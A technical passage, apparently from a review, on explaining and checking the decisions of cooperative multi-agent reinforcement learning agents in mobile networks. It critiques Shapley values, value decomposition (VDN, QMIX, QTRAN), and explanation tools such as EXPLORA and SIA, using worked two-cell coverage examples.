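All these methods depend on knowing the reward that other actions would have earned. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much can be learned about contributions from the policies alone. The paper's "Intended Cooperation Values" score an agent by how much its actions change its teammates' certainty about what to do.

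An agent is certain if its policy puts most of the probability on one action. The paper measures this as

certainty of agent j = log |Aⱼ| − H(Aⱼ | s)

where |Aⱼ| is the number of actions available to j and H is the entropy of its policy in state s. The method puts the agents in a random order and applies their actions to the state one at a time. After agent i's action, it recalculates the policies of the agents later in the order and adds up the changes in their certainty. Agent i's score is the average of these sums over orders and time steps. The idea comes from Shapley values, but the scores measure information, so they don't divide up the reward.

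Suppose B could observe A's coverage and its policy were partly random. While A keeps its coverage, B is equally likely to keep or expand its own, so the uncertainty about B's action is 1 bit. Once A shrinks its coverage, B expands with probability 0.9, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. A's action gets a score of 0.53, the size of that drop. With the original policies, the score would be zero, because each cell's load fully determines its action.

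Whether such a score reflects a real contribution depends on the task. Selmonaj and colleagues tested three:

- In a *foraging game*, three agents had to surround the same apple and pick it up together. When one agent took its place below the apple, the others became more certain where to go, and the expected reward rose. Over 500 episodes, actions that made teammates more certain also tended to raise their expected rewards.
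- In a *game of tag*, approaching predators made the prey more certain, presumably because it had to flee, but lowered its expected reward. The predators themselves did better by keeping their options open.
- In *simulated football*, teammates made the striker more certain and raised the expected reward just before one goal. On average over 50 episodes, though, they had no noticeable effect on the player with the ball, and the researchers concede that certainty and expected reward do not strictly match.

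The scores therefore track team performance best when success requires every agent to commit to one plan. They can mislead when flexibility is valuable or when an agent is certain only because it has no good alternative. For example, a cell that filled a neighbour with users might make that neighbour very certain to shrink, and the first cell would get credit for this certainty. Selmonaj and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to interpret the scores, so someone has to know in advance whether certainty is a good sign.

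The method can work from stored states, which would suit a live network better than running rollouts would. But it needs every agent's policy and assumes that agents observe the full state. With partial observation, the scores may be less accurate, because an action has no effect on the policy of a teammate that can't see it. The method also assumes that each action changes only the acting agent's part of the state. An antenna's tilt immediately changes the signal quality of its neighbour's users, so an engineer would have to adapt the method.

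### Why a contribution is not a reason

A shrank its coverage twice, for the same reason each time. Compared with keeping its coverage, this raised the shared reward by 10 points at noon, when B's load was low, but lowered it by 2.5 points on a day when both loads were high.

An agent can also make the same contribution for different reasons. If a technician had set A to shrink at noon every day, its Shapley value at noon would still be 10, since the calculation uses only actions and rewards. An operator could predict what A would do at one o'clock from its load and policy, but not from its Shapley value.

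Contributions can help explain how an agent learned its policy. SQDDPG rewards each agent according to its estimated Shapley value, so an agent trained with it may shrink under high load because shrinking brought it more credit in the past. We would need the credit scores from training to support that explanation, and the 10 points from noon could not replace them.

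## What can a shared reward not explain?

At noon, A and B both received a reward of 90, and a third cell that had done nothing useful would also have received 90. The reward measures how well the joint action worked. It is sometimes impossible to infer each cell's contribution from it, and some common methods for doing so give misleading answers.

### Actions that make sense only together

When A's load is high and B's is low, shrinking A's coverage loses 5 points if B keeps its coverage but gains 25 if B expands, because 30 points appear only when A shrinks and B expands together. The Shapley values, 10 for A and 20 for B, each include half of those 30 points. This is a fair way to divide them, but it hides the fact that shrinking A's coverage can lose or gain points depending on what B does.

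The best reply is to explain the two actions together instead of separately: "A shrank and B expanded because the two together gain 30 points, although A's part alone would lose 5." This explanation leaves nothing out and requires only four rewards. Explaining actions together gets harder with more cells. A network of 27 cells has 351 pairs and 2,925 groups of three, so someone has to decide which combinations to examine.

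### What happens if we add up one term per agent

Value decomposition avoids combinations by giving each agent a term of its own. The simplest version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the team's value is a sum:

Q(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training fits the sum of the agents' terms to the shared reward. In operation, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, without consulting the others. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the terms can also estimate how much each agent contributed. If so, A could itself provide part of the explanation of the joint action.

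We can test this on the two cells by finding the sum that best fits the four rewards, with equal weight on each. The average reward is 72.5 when A shrinks and 62.5 when it keeps its coverage, so A's term for shrinking is 10 higher. By the same calculation, B's term for expanding is 20 higher.

| A's action | B's action | True reward | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 60 | 52.5 | −7.5 |
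| Shrink | Keep | 55 | 62.5 | +7.5 |
| Keep | Expand | 65 | 72.5 | +7.5 |
| Shrink | Expand | 90 | 82.5 | −7.5 |

Every entry is off by 7.5, a quarter of the 30 points that depend on both agents' actions together. In the sum, A's shrinking adds 10 points whatever B does, but its true effect is −5 or +25, depending on B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more generally that a sum cannot represent many coordination tasks.

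The right joint action still has the highest fitted value, 82.5, so the agents would still choose it. Albrecht and colleagues found the same when they trained VDN on a small game that gives a reward of 10 if both agents choose action B and 0 otherwise. Every learned value was wrong by about 2.5, yet the agents chose correctly. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the terms describe the agents' contributions.

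The +10 also depends on the training data. If B had expanded in 90% of the data, independently of A, the best fit would give A's shrinking 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 25 = 22 points. If B had expanded in only 10%, it would give −2 points, even though the rewards are the same in both cases. Because A doesn't observe B's load, a real VDN would have to use the same term for A when both loads are high.

The term does explain how an agent trained with VDN chooses, because the agent compares the values in its own term. "A shrank because its term for shrinking was 10 higher" therefore correctly describes how A chose, but not what shrinking achieved.

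In another experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, agent 1 first chose which of two games the pair would play. One paid up to 9, and the other was the game that paid 10 for the right combination. VDN's estimate for the second game was only about 7.5, so agent 1 chose the first and the pair earned 9. An explanation that cited the 7.5 would correctly give the agent's reason but underestimate what the pair could have earned.

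### A more flexible mixture

QMIX, a widely used successor to VDN, replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' terms. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a second network that reads the full state during training and produces the mixing weights. These weights can never be negative, so raising one agent's term never lowers the team's value. Under this restriction, called monotonicity, the agents' individual best actions together form the joint action with the highest mixed value.

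QMIX cannot represent the two cells' table either. If A's term is higher for shrinking than for keeping, then whatever B does, the mixture's output must be at least as high for shrinking as for keeping. But when B keeps its coverage, shrinking earns 55 and keeping earns 60. If A's term is higher for keeping, the output must be at least as high for keeping, but when B expands, shrinking earns 90 and keeping earns 65. If the terms are equal, the output is the same for both of A's actions, which is wrong whether B keeps or expands.

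*MAVEN* (2019) calls such value functions nonmonotonic because an agent's ranking of its own actions changes with the other agents' actions. The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), acknowledges the limit but adds that QMIX can approximate these functions better than VDN. It does so here, where the closest monotonic fit sets both rewards for "B keeps" to 57.5 and matches the other two exactly. But this fit makes shrinking look harmless when B keeps its coverage, so the operator is not warned that A's action depends on B's.

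The individual terms also become harder to interpret. Albrecht and colleagues trained both methods on a game in which each agent adds exactly 4 points by switching to its better action. For each agent, VDN's terms for the two actions differed by 4. QMIX's differed by 0.77 for one agent and 0.89 for the other, and the mixing network converted these into the correct rewards. Even in VDN, only these differences are meaningful, since adding 100 to all of A's terms and subtracting 100 from all of B's leaves every total unchanged. Researchers often call the terms "utilities" because no single term estimates a reward that any agent will receive.

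A wrong value function can produce a poor policy, although *MAVEN* points out that it need not. In the Climbing game, the best joint action earns 11, but if one agent plays its part and the other picks the wrong alternative, the team loses 30. VDN valued the best joint action at about −9 and settled on one that earns 5. QMIX valued it at about −11 and settled on one that earns 6. An explanation based on either value function would have presented the best joint action as a serious mistake.

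### Richer models of the joint value

Some methods drop the restriction. QTRAN trains an unrestricted network to estimate the value of the joint action, along with a sum of individual terms that the agents use to choose their actions. In the Climbing game, it found the best joint action and estimated its value at 11.01.

An explainer would have to use the unrestricted network, because the sum of the terms only needs to lead to the right choice. For one joint action that earns −30, the unrestricted network gave −30.25 and the sum gave 8.96. The unrestricted network wasn't always accurate either, and gave 5.73 for a joint action that earns 0. It also takes every agent's history and action as input, so A couldn't compute its output from A's own record alone. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation* reports that QTRAN is hard to train and performs poorly on complex tasks.

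Weighted QMIX, another extension, focuses on estimating the values of joint actions that may be best. This suits control, but explanations also require accurate values for rejected actions, such as A keeping its coverage.

Pairwise terms suit the two cells better because an edge in a coordination graph can store all four rewards. But the agents then have to exchange messages to choose a joint action, which they don't have to do with VDN or QMIX.

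### Explainable value decomposition in mobile networks

In two papers, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Ericsson describe value decomposition as a way to explain mobile-network control. Both papers report better network performance, but neither tests whether an agent's term in the decomposition matches the effect of changing that agent's action.

*Prioritized Value-Decomposition Network for Explainable AI-Enabled Network Slicing* (Salehi, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) studies one simulated base station with two slices. One agent assigns radio resources to ten users who need low delay, and the other to five mobile broadband users. The method adds up the agents' individual value functions, as VDN does, but also lets the low-delay agent choose first and passes what that agent has learned to the other. The reward includes a penalty meant to discourage each agent from harming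 the other's slice.

Compared with independent agents, delay fell by 35% and throughput rose by 67%. Compared with VDN, delay fell by 22% and throughput rose by 16%. These are sizeable gains in control. The paper also argues that splitting the value into contributions helps operators understand decisions, but it doesn't show the two contributions for any decision.

A sum is also a doubtful model because both slices share limited radio resources. How much one slice gains from an extra share can depend on how much the other needs it. The researchers could have checked the terms by holding one agent's allocation fixed, changing the second agent's, and comparing the change in reward with the change in the second agent's term.

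An earlier study offers more to inspect. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, trained three agents that set the data rates of an augmented-reality stream, a virtual-reality stream and a cloud game. They split the team's value both by agent and by type of reward:

Q(s, **a**) = Σᵢ Σ_c σ_{c,i} Q_{c,i}

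Here i is the agent, c is the component (delay, share of packets delivered, or data rate), and σ is the component's weight. Three agents and three components give nine parts. The researchers built versions of this for VDN, QMIX and QTRAN.

The best version, based on QMIX, cut delay by 33.3% and packet loss by 67.9% on average compared with a rule-based method. The published comparison doesn't include a version of QMIX that leaves the value unsplit, so we can't tell from it whether splitting the value helped or hurt.

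How much a reward component matters to an agent's decision depends on how its value differs between the chosen action and the alternatives. Packet delivery had the highest average value in almost every case, and Iturria-Rivera and colleagues conclude that it mattered most to the agents' decisions, but the average alone doesn't show this. If nearly every data rate delivered the packets, this component would be high for all of them and would give an agent no reason to prefer one.

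The paper proposes a measure of such differences, but the formula is flawed because its result can never be negative. For each component, it takes the *highest* value that any action achieves and subtracts the average for higher or lower data rates. Suppose an agent chooses the lowest of three data rates, and the data-rate component values the three at 0, 1 and 2. The choice is the worst for this component, yet the formula gives 0 for the comparison with higher rates and 1.5 for the comparison with lower ones. The researchers take the positive results as a sign that the chosen actions were superior, but the formula would have produced the same results for any choice.

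The proof that the value splits by agent doesn't cover the reward used in the experiments. It assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards, one per agent, but the experiments used the lowest score among the three users for each component. Suppose two users score 0.5 for packet delivery and the third scores 1. Raising only one of the lower scores to 1 leaves the team's score at 0.5, while raising both to 1 brings the team's score to 1. No sum of individual terms can represent this gain, because it requires both users to improve.

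### What separate reward components can add

Splitting the reward by type of outcome is still useful because it can show where an interaction arises. Suppose the two cells' reward counts users near the antennas separately from users along the border between the cells. The invented figures below add up to the original rewards.

| A's action | B's action | Near the antennas | Along the border | Total |
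|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Shrink | Keep | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Keep | Expand | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Shrink | Expand | 55 | 35 | 90 |

Shrinking A's coverage gains 15 points near the antennas, whatever B does. Along the border, it loses 20 points if B keeps its coverage unchanged and gains 10 if B expands. The whole interaction of 30 points therefore comes from the border, where B has to take over the users that A gives up. An engineer can check this against a coverage map. The split doesn't determine how to divide credit for the 30 points between the cells, and it works only if the network measures the two groups of users separately.

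### Two solutions that are equally good

Sometimes even a complete table of rewards can't explain the joint action. Suppose both loads are low, and the team does best if one cell covers most of the area while the other shrinks to avoid interference. It makes no difference which cell does which:

| | B shrinks | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A shrinks** | 60 | 85 |
| **A expands** | 85 | 70 |

An engineer retrains the cells, and A learns to shrink while B learns to expand. The reward explains why one cell shrinks and the other expands, but not why A is the one that shrinks.

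Chance early in training may explain why A shrinks and B expands. Compared with shrinking, expanding earns A 25 more points if B shrinks and 15 fewer if B expands. If B happened to expand 70% of the time at first, A would lose an average of 3 points by expanding, so it would learn to shrink. B would then have more reason to expand, and the arrangement would become a convention. With different random choices at the start, the cells could have ended up in opposite roles.

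Value decomposition can make such a convention look like a difference in value. Albrecht and colleagues require that a joint action be best for the team *if and only if* each agent's part is best according to its own term. For the two conventions to count as equally good, A's term would have to give shrinking and expanding the same value, and so would B's. But then both cells shrinking would also count as a best joint action, and it earns only 60. No set of individual terms can meet the requirement here, however flexibly they are combined. The terms have to favour one convention, and an operator who read them could wrongly conclude that A is better suited to shrinking.

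Training history can also explain why a team gets less reward than it could. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task in which two agents must collect an item together, and an agent that tries alone is penalized 0.6. One standard algorithm learned never to collect anything. Another, which assumes during training that the other agent will play its part in the best outcome, eventually learned to collect the item. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

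To find out whether an arrangement is a convention, an engineer could retrain the team several times from different random starts. If A shrinks in about half the runs, chance probably decided it, but if A always shrinks, the engineer should look for a real difference between the cells or a bias in the training. Agents that share one neural network often receive an identification number as an extra input. Without it, two cells with the same observations and a deterministic policy would always act alike. "A shrank because it is cell 1" may then accurately describe the policy, even though the number has nothing to do with radio coverage.

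Engineers can avoid the puzzle by choosing the convention themselves. For example, if they write a rule that the cell with the lower number shrinks, that rule explains which cell shrinks.

### Idle and redundant agents

A shared reward can also reinforce actions that achieve nothing. In another foraging example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots try to collect an item, and all receive a reward of 1 when it is collected. Two have enough combined skill to pick it up. The third is too weak for its attempt to contribute, but the reward still reinforces both that attempt and the moves that led to it. The explanation "It acted this way because similar actions brought rewards" may be true of the third robot, even though its action was useless.

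Value decomposition can partly help by identifying an agent whose actions make no difference, because the best additive fit gives all of that agent's actions the same value. This works only if the agent's actions vary independently of the others' in the training data. Suppose a third cell, C, has no effect on service but shrinks whenever A does. If both shrink while B expands, the gain is 25 points. An additive fit can assign all 25 to A, all 25 to C, or any split between them, and match the data equally well.

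With QMIX, an explainer has to look at the mixing weights as well as the agents' terms. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which one agent's term has a weight of zero. That term could be much higher for one action than for the others without affecting the team's value. Albrecht and colleagues don't expect a weight of exactly zero in practice, but a very small one would be almost as misleading to someone who read only the terms.

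Redundant agents are different, because the team needs at least one of them. Suppose either of two cells can serve a stadium crowd. The reward is 90 if at least one does and 60 if neither does. The best additive fit, weighting all four combinations of actions equally, gives each cell 15 points for serving the crowd. It predicts a reward of 97.5 if both serve it, although the maximum is 90. A monotonic mixture can represent these rewards exactly, since serving the crowd never lowers the reward, but its individual terms don't show that one cell can replace the other. An operator who wants to save energy needs to know that either cell can stop serving the crowd, but not both.

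## How can an explanation be checked and used in a running network?

Before acting on an explanation, an operator needs to check it against what the agents do. User studies can show that people understand an explanation, but not that it is correct. Suppose an explainer that sees only cell A's observations outputs, "A shrank because its load was high, and B probably expanded." No published study appears to have applied all four of the tests below to an explanation of this kind.

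### Can it predict the other agents' actions?

The claim about B is the easier one to test, because B's log records its actions. An engineer builds the explainer from some days of records, applies it to A's observations from other days, and counts how often it names B's action correctly. The records should be split by whole days, because readings taken fifteen minutes apart are often so similar that a random split would test the explainer on near-copies of its training data.

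In the two-cell network, the best possible rate is 80%, so an explainer that scores 65% is failing to use information in A's observation, perhaps because its model of B's policy is poor. One that scores 95% has probably used something A did not observe, such as the shared reward. With 100 test cases, chance typically moves the score by about four points, so a score of 77% would not be a concern.

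In a real network, nobody knows the best possible rate. An engineer can estimate it by training the strongest available model to predict B's action from A's observations, though a better model might still exist.

An engineer can detect overconfidence by giving each prediction a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the action B took. If B expands 80% of the time, the prediction "B expanded, 80% likely" averages a penalty of 0.72 bits, and "B expanded, 95% likely" averages 0.92 bits. Counting correct guesses would miss this difference because both predictions are right equally often.

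### Does the action change when the stated cause changes?

A perfect score on the first test wouldn't show why A shrank. To test the stated reasons, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* suggests running the system on hypothetical scenarios to confirm that varying those reasons changes its behaviour. Here the engineer replaces the high load in the input to A's policy with a low one and changes nothing else. A then expands, which shows that its load affected its decision.

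The engineer has to check whether the specific action being explained changes. Suppose the explanation had been "A shrank because B's load was low." Raising B's load in a simulator changes the joint action because B now shrinks, but A still shrinks as before, so the explanation is false.

A factor can matter even if changing it alone has no effect. If a cell shrinks whenever its load or its interference is high, and both are high, it will still shrink when only one is lowered. The engineer should lower both together before rejecting the explanation. Tests should avoid impossible inputs, such as a full load with no phones connected.

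### Do different agents' views agree?

At noon, the explanation from A's view is that A shrank and B probably expanded. This is consistent with the explanation from B's view, that B expanded and A probably shrank. When both loads are high, both cells shrink, but A's view still suggests that B expanded, and B's view suggests that A expanded.

Neither explainer is faulty in this case, because each gave the right probabilities for the load it had. The contradiction shows that one view is not enough and that the operator should fetch both logs. The two loads match 20% of the time, so contradictions should occur about as often. If the rate rose to 40%, the pattern of loads or one of the policies would probably have changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two explainers built from the same outdated records can make the same mistake.

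### Does it survive a change in traffic?

A new stadium or a holiday can change how the two loads are related. The table covers cases where A's load is high and neither policy has changed.

| The two loads are… | B expands | Best possible rate of correct guesses | Rate for the old explanation | Expected reward if A shrinks | Expected reward if A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposite 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 81 | 63 |
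| unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67.5 | 60 |
| the same 80% of the time | 20% | 80% | 20% | 54 | 57 |

If the loads become unrelated, rebuilding the explainer won't help, because A's load no longer carries any information about B. If the loads usually match, rebuilding it from new records would bring the score back to 80%. A still shrinks because its load is high in every row, so that part of the explanation remains correct. But any added claim that shrinking has the higher expected reward is false in the last row. The fault there is in A's policy, which follows a rule that no longer gives the higher expected reward, and retraining it would fix the problem.

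### Using disagreement to find failures

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also looks for disagreement between agents, but in their value estimates. Its premise is that agents trained on one shared reward should expect about the same total reward from the same situation. For each agent, the method takes the highest Q-value among the agent's own actions, given its own observation, and adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

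D(s) = Σ | max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ |

A state has a "Q-value gap" if D(s) exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that roughly one starting state in ten qualifies. Their method, DisQ, calculates D(s) for the starting state of each possible test episode and runs the episode only if there is a gap. This saves simulation time, because checking a state takes only one pass through each agent's network.

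The researchers tested 16 teams of two to six agents in four simulated tasks. Agents shared one neural network in half the teams and had separate networks in the rest. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% for that team under random testing. They applied DisQ to random starting states and to a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting states that produced the lowest rewards. The table gives failures out of episodes run, and its first column of results adds up the paper's figures for all 16 teams.

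| Starting states | All 16 teams | Speaker guides listener, separate networks | Three agents cover landmarks, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21,324 of 400,000 (5.3%) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) |
| Random, only with a gap | 4,354 of 59,632 (7.3%) | 491 of 4,310 (11.4%) | 138 of 4,026 (3.4%) |
| Genetic search | 48,471 of 399,974 (12.1%) | 2,691 of 25,000 (10.8%) | 5,166 of 24,987 (20.7%) |
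| Genetic search, only with a gap | 11,196 of 81,521 (13.7%) | 1,008 of 4,444 (22.7%) | 215 of 3,648 (5.9%) |

In the speaker task, the gap doubled the failure rate of each search. Across all the teams, though, most of the improvement came from the genetic search. The gap made both searches worse in the landmark task with three agents and a shared network, and it made no significant difference in a game where the agents' starting positions hardly affect the result.

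A low reward doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate, since one agent may have played badly. The researchers therefore checked how often agents collided in the two-agent landmark task. With separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. Many failures also came without warning. Of the 291 failures in that setting, 65 had a gap at the start, 173 developed one later and 53 never had one.

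The paper also presents the gap as an explanation of failures, which is less convincing. In one of its two examples, the agents' estimates were both around −40 and differed by 4.5, while the team's reward was −83. Both estimates were wrong by about the same large amount, so the small disagreement between them accounts for little of the failure.

Partial observation can also make the gap between agents' estimates misleading. Suppose cells A and B mirror each other, so the team earns 90 when the loads are opposite, 45 when both are high and 70 when both are low, and suppose each cell's estimates are exactly right. A cell with a high load then expects 81, as before, and a cell with a low load expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86. At noon, when the loads are opposite, the estimates differ by 5 and the team earns 90. When both loads are high, the estimates are equal and the team earns only 45. A check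 based on the gap would therefore flag the good outcome and miss the bad one. Calculating the gap also requires every agent's observation and value function, so A couldn't run this check alone.

### Explanations as a training signal

*XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (Eldeeb, Chergui and Debbah, 2026) uses explanations to train a team of agents. In its simulation, three network slices share one server, and each slice has an agent that requests part of the server's processing capacity. Each agent observes its own traffic, its two queues and how far its last allocation was from a default. If the total requested exceeds the server's capacity, the simulator counts a conflict and applies the default split. The agents learned only from 10,000 recorded steps in which actions were random.

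The method, X-CODE, has five steps:

1. Train one value function per agent on part of the records, so that their sum fits the team's value, as in VDN.
2. On the remaining records, use SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, to attribute the team's value to the features each agent observed. Swap the parts around until every record has attributions.
3. Score how strongly the attributions concentrate on a few features.
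4. Raise the recorded reward of steps with above-average scores and lower it for the others.
5. Train the agents again on the altered rewards.

The explanation therefore controls only the rewards in the training data. When the network is running, the agents choose their actions as in VDN, without using messages or the explanation.

X-CODE had no conflicts in the test episodes. Its median delay was close to that of agents that learned by trial and error and exchanged messages, and lower than that of independent agents without messages. It had lower delays than the other methods trained on recorded data, including QMIX, which avoided conflicts by leaving capacity unused. The paper reports that X-CODE reached decisions 88% faster than the messaging agents under an assumed message delay. The speedup comes from sending no messages, so VDN and QMIX would have it too.

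A better test of the explanations' role is to remove the bonus and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Without the bonus, the agents requested too little capacity and delays rose. A moderate bonus gave the best results, and a large one made them worse. Eldeeb and colleagues acknowledge that altering the rewards can change which policy is best. They did not compare the bonus with a random one of the same size, which would have shown whether the attributions themselves helped.

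The score also measures more than concentration, because it exponentiates the size of each attribution and so gives large attributions more weight. In an invented example with four features, attributions of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 score almost 0 out of a possible 1, although they are entirely concentrated on one feature. Attributions of 3, 1, 1 and 1 score 0.34. The lower delays are therefore evidence that this bonus improved training in one simulated system, but they don't show that the agents' decisions became easier to explain.

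### Steering a controller with its own record

Explanations can also help to overrule an action before it takes effect. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) did this for a controller that divides one base station's radio resources among three slices and chooses a scheduling rule for each. A separate neural network compressed the measurements before they reached the controller, so SHAP could rate only the compressed numbers, which an operator cannot interpret. SHAP also took up to 26 hours.

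EXPLORA links actions to their effects instead. It builds a graph in which each node is an action and arrows join consecutive actions. Each node stores the bitrates, packet counts and queue sizes that followed its action. A decision tree then summarises which changes of action went with which changes in the network. The whole process took 2.3 seconds on average. For a controller that favoured high bitrates, changing both the resources and the scheduling rule tended to raise the bitrate, while changing only the resources lowered it. The evidence for the second pattern is slim, because only two of the 21 data points in the published tree fall in the branches for resource-only changes.

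To steer the controller, EXPLORA looks up the average reward that followed the proposed action before. If that average is below the recent average, it checks which actions have previously followed the controller's last one and substitutes the best of them, provided it has a higher expected reward. Fiandrino and colleagues tested this on a network emulator with seven base stations and 42 phones, using station locations from Rome. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4% and improved the tail of the distribution by 10%.

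Two successors describe the network in symbols, such as "throughput is high and rising", so that people can read the conditions behind an action. *SymbXRL* (2026) also uses its descriptions to steer a controller towards an operator's goals, and reports that this improves performance and makes it practical to stop training early.

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to controllers that use forecasts. For each measurement, SIA records the direction of the latest change, the current level and the forecast trend. In the paper's example, throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second while the forecast is falling, and SIA records this as "increased to high, forecast dropping". Each measurement has its own small graph, with at most 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 nodes.

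SIA rates each measurement's influence on a decision by comparing how often the controller took each action when that measurement was in its current state with the average of these frequencies over all measurements. It lowers the rating if the controller's choice differs from the action it took most often in that state. SIA produces an explanation in 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 141 milliseconds for SHAP.

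This speed comes from using past frequencies, which can't separate a cause from a correlation. In the earlier case, A receives B's load but ignores it, yet at noon B's load would have an influence of 0.06 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for A's load. If A's load were the only measurement, its influence would be zero because it would equal the average, even though A's load fully determines A's action. Changing each load and watching A's response would expose both errors.

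SIA helped its developers find design faults. A video-streaming agent received forecasts for bandwidth but only past values for throughput, and it had learned to focus on the wrong moments in the throughput data. Its bitrate was 1.8% higher than that of an agent without forecasts before a redesign, and 9% higher afterward. The redesign also added forecasts of two more measurements and changed the forecasting model, so correcting the mismatch may not account for the whole gain.

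SIA can also replace a controller's action with one that did better in the past under similar current and forecast conditions. This raised a slicing controller's reward by 25.7%, compared with 1.8% for EXPLORA, which had no forecasts. Jabbari and colleagues note that SIA depends on accurate forecasts, needs time to fill its graphs and is sensitive to the number of levels used for each measurement.

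### From one controller to a team

EXPLORA, SymbXRL and SIA each explain one controller. If A had its own EXPLORA graph, the node for "shrink" would mix rewards of 90 and 45, because the reward also depends on what B did. A graph for the whole team would have to record joint actions and the conditions at each cell. With three possible tilt changes per cell, seven cells have 3⁷ = 2,187 joint actions. Limiting each graph to one cell and its closest neighbours would reduce that number, but would still require the logs from all of those cells.

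SIA uses a separate graph for each measurement, which keeps the graphs small but leaves out combinations of measurements. One graph would contain "A's load is high" and another "B's load is high", but neither would show that the team does badly when both are true. A team version would need graphs for at least some pairs of measurements, much as a coordination graph has values for pairs of agents.

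Steering several agents at once is harder still. Suppose both loads are high and both cells are about to shrink, for a reward of 45. A steering tool at A calculates that keeping A's coverage would raise the reward to 55, and a similar tool at B calculates the same for B. If both tools intervene, the reward is 50 (the figure from the earlier Shapley example), which is less than either change alone would give. The tools would have to coordinate on a joint change or take turns. An engineer could first have them log their proposals without applying them, and test the combinations in a simulator.

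### What to record with an explanation

EXPLORA can store each explanation with the state and action it refers to, so that engineers can examine it later. For a team, the record also has to make clear what the explainer could not observe. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* asks how reliable a system's explanations are and how its developers ensure this, and whether each explanation states its confidence and how far it generalises. A record for the noon decision could look like this, with invented test results and dates:

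| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A shrank its coverage at 12:00. B's action is inferred. |
| View | A's load only, with no message or measurement from B |
| Data | Logs from both cells for 1–30 September, both cells' current policies, and rewards from a simulator |
| Reason for A's action | High load |
| Baseline action | A keeps its coverage |
| Uncertainty | B expanded with probability 80%. Expected reward is 81 for shrinking (90 or 45) and 63 for keeping (65 or 55). |
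| Scope | Shrinking has the higher expected reward as long as B expands in more than 29% of such cases |
| Tests | B's action predicted correctly in 79% of 500 cases from other days. A expanded when its load was set to low. |

The record should include the baseline, because the average gain of 18 points depends on it, and the two possible rewards, because the average of 81 never occurs. The 29% limit, found by setting the two expected rewards equal, gives the operator something to monitor as traffic changes. An update to B's policy could make the record out of date without changing A's log, so the record should identify the version of each policy, and an engineer should repeat the tests whenever a policy changes.
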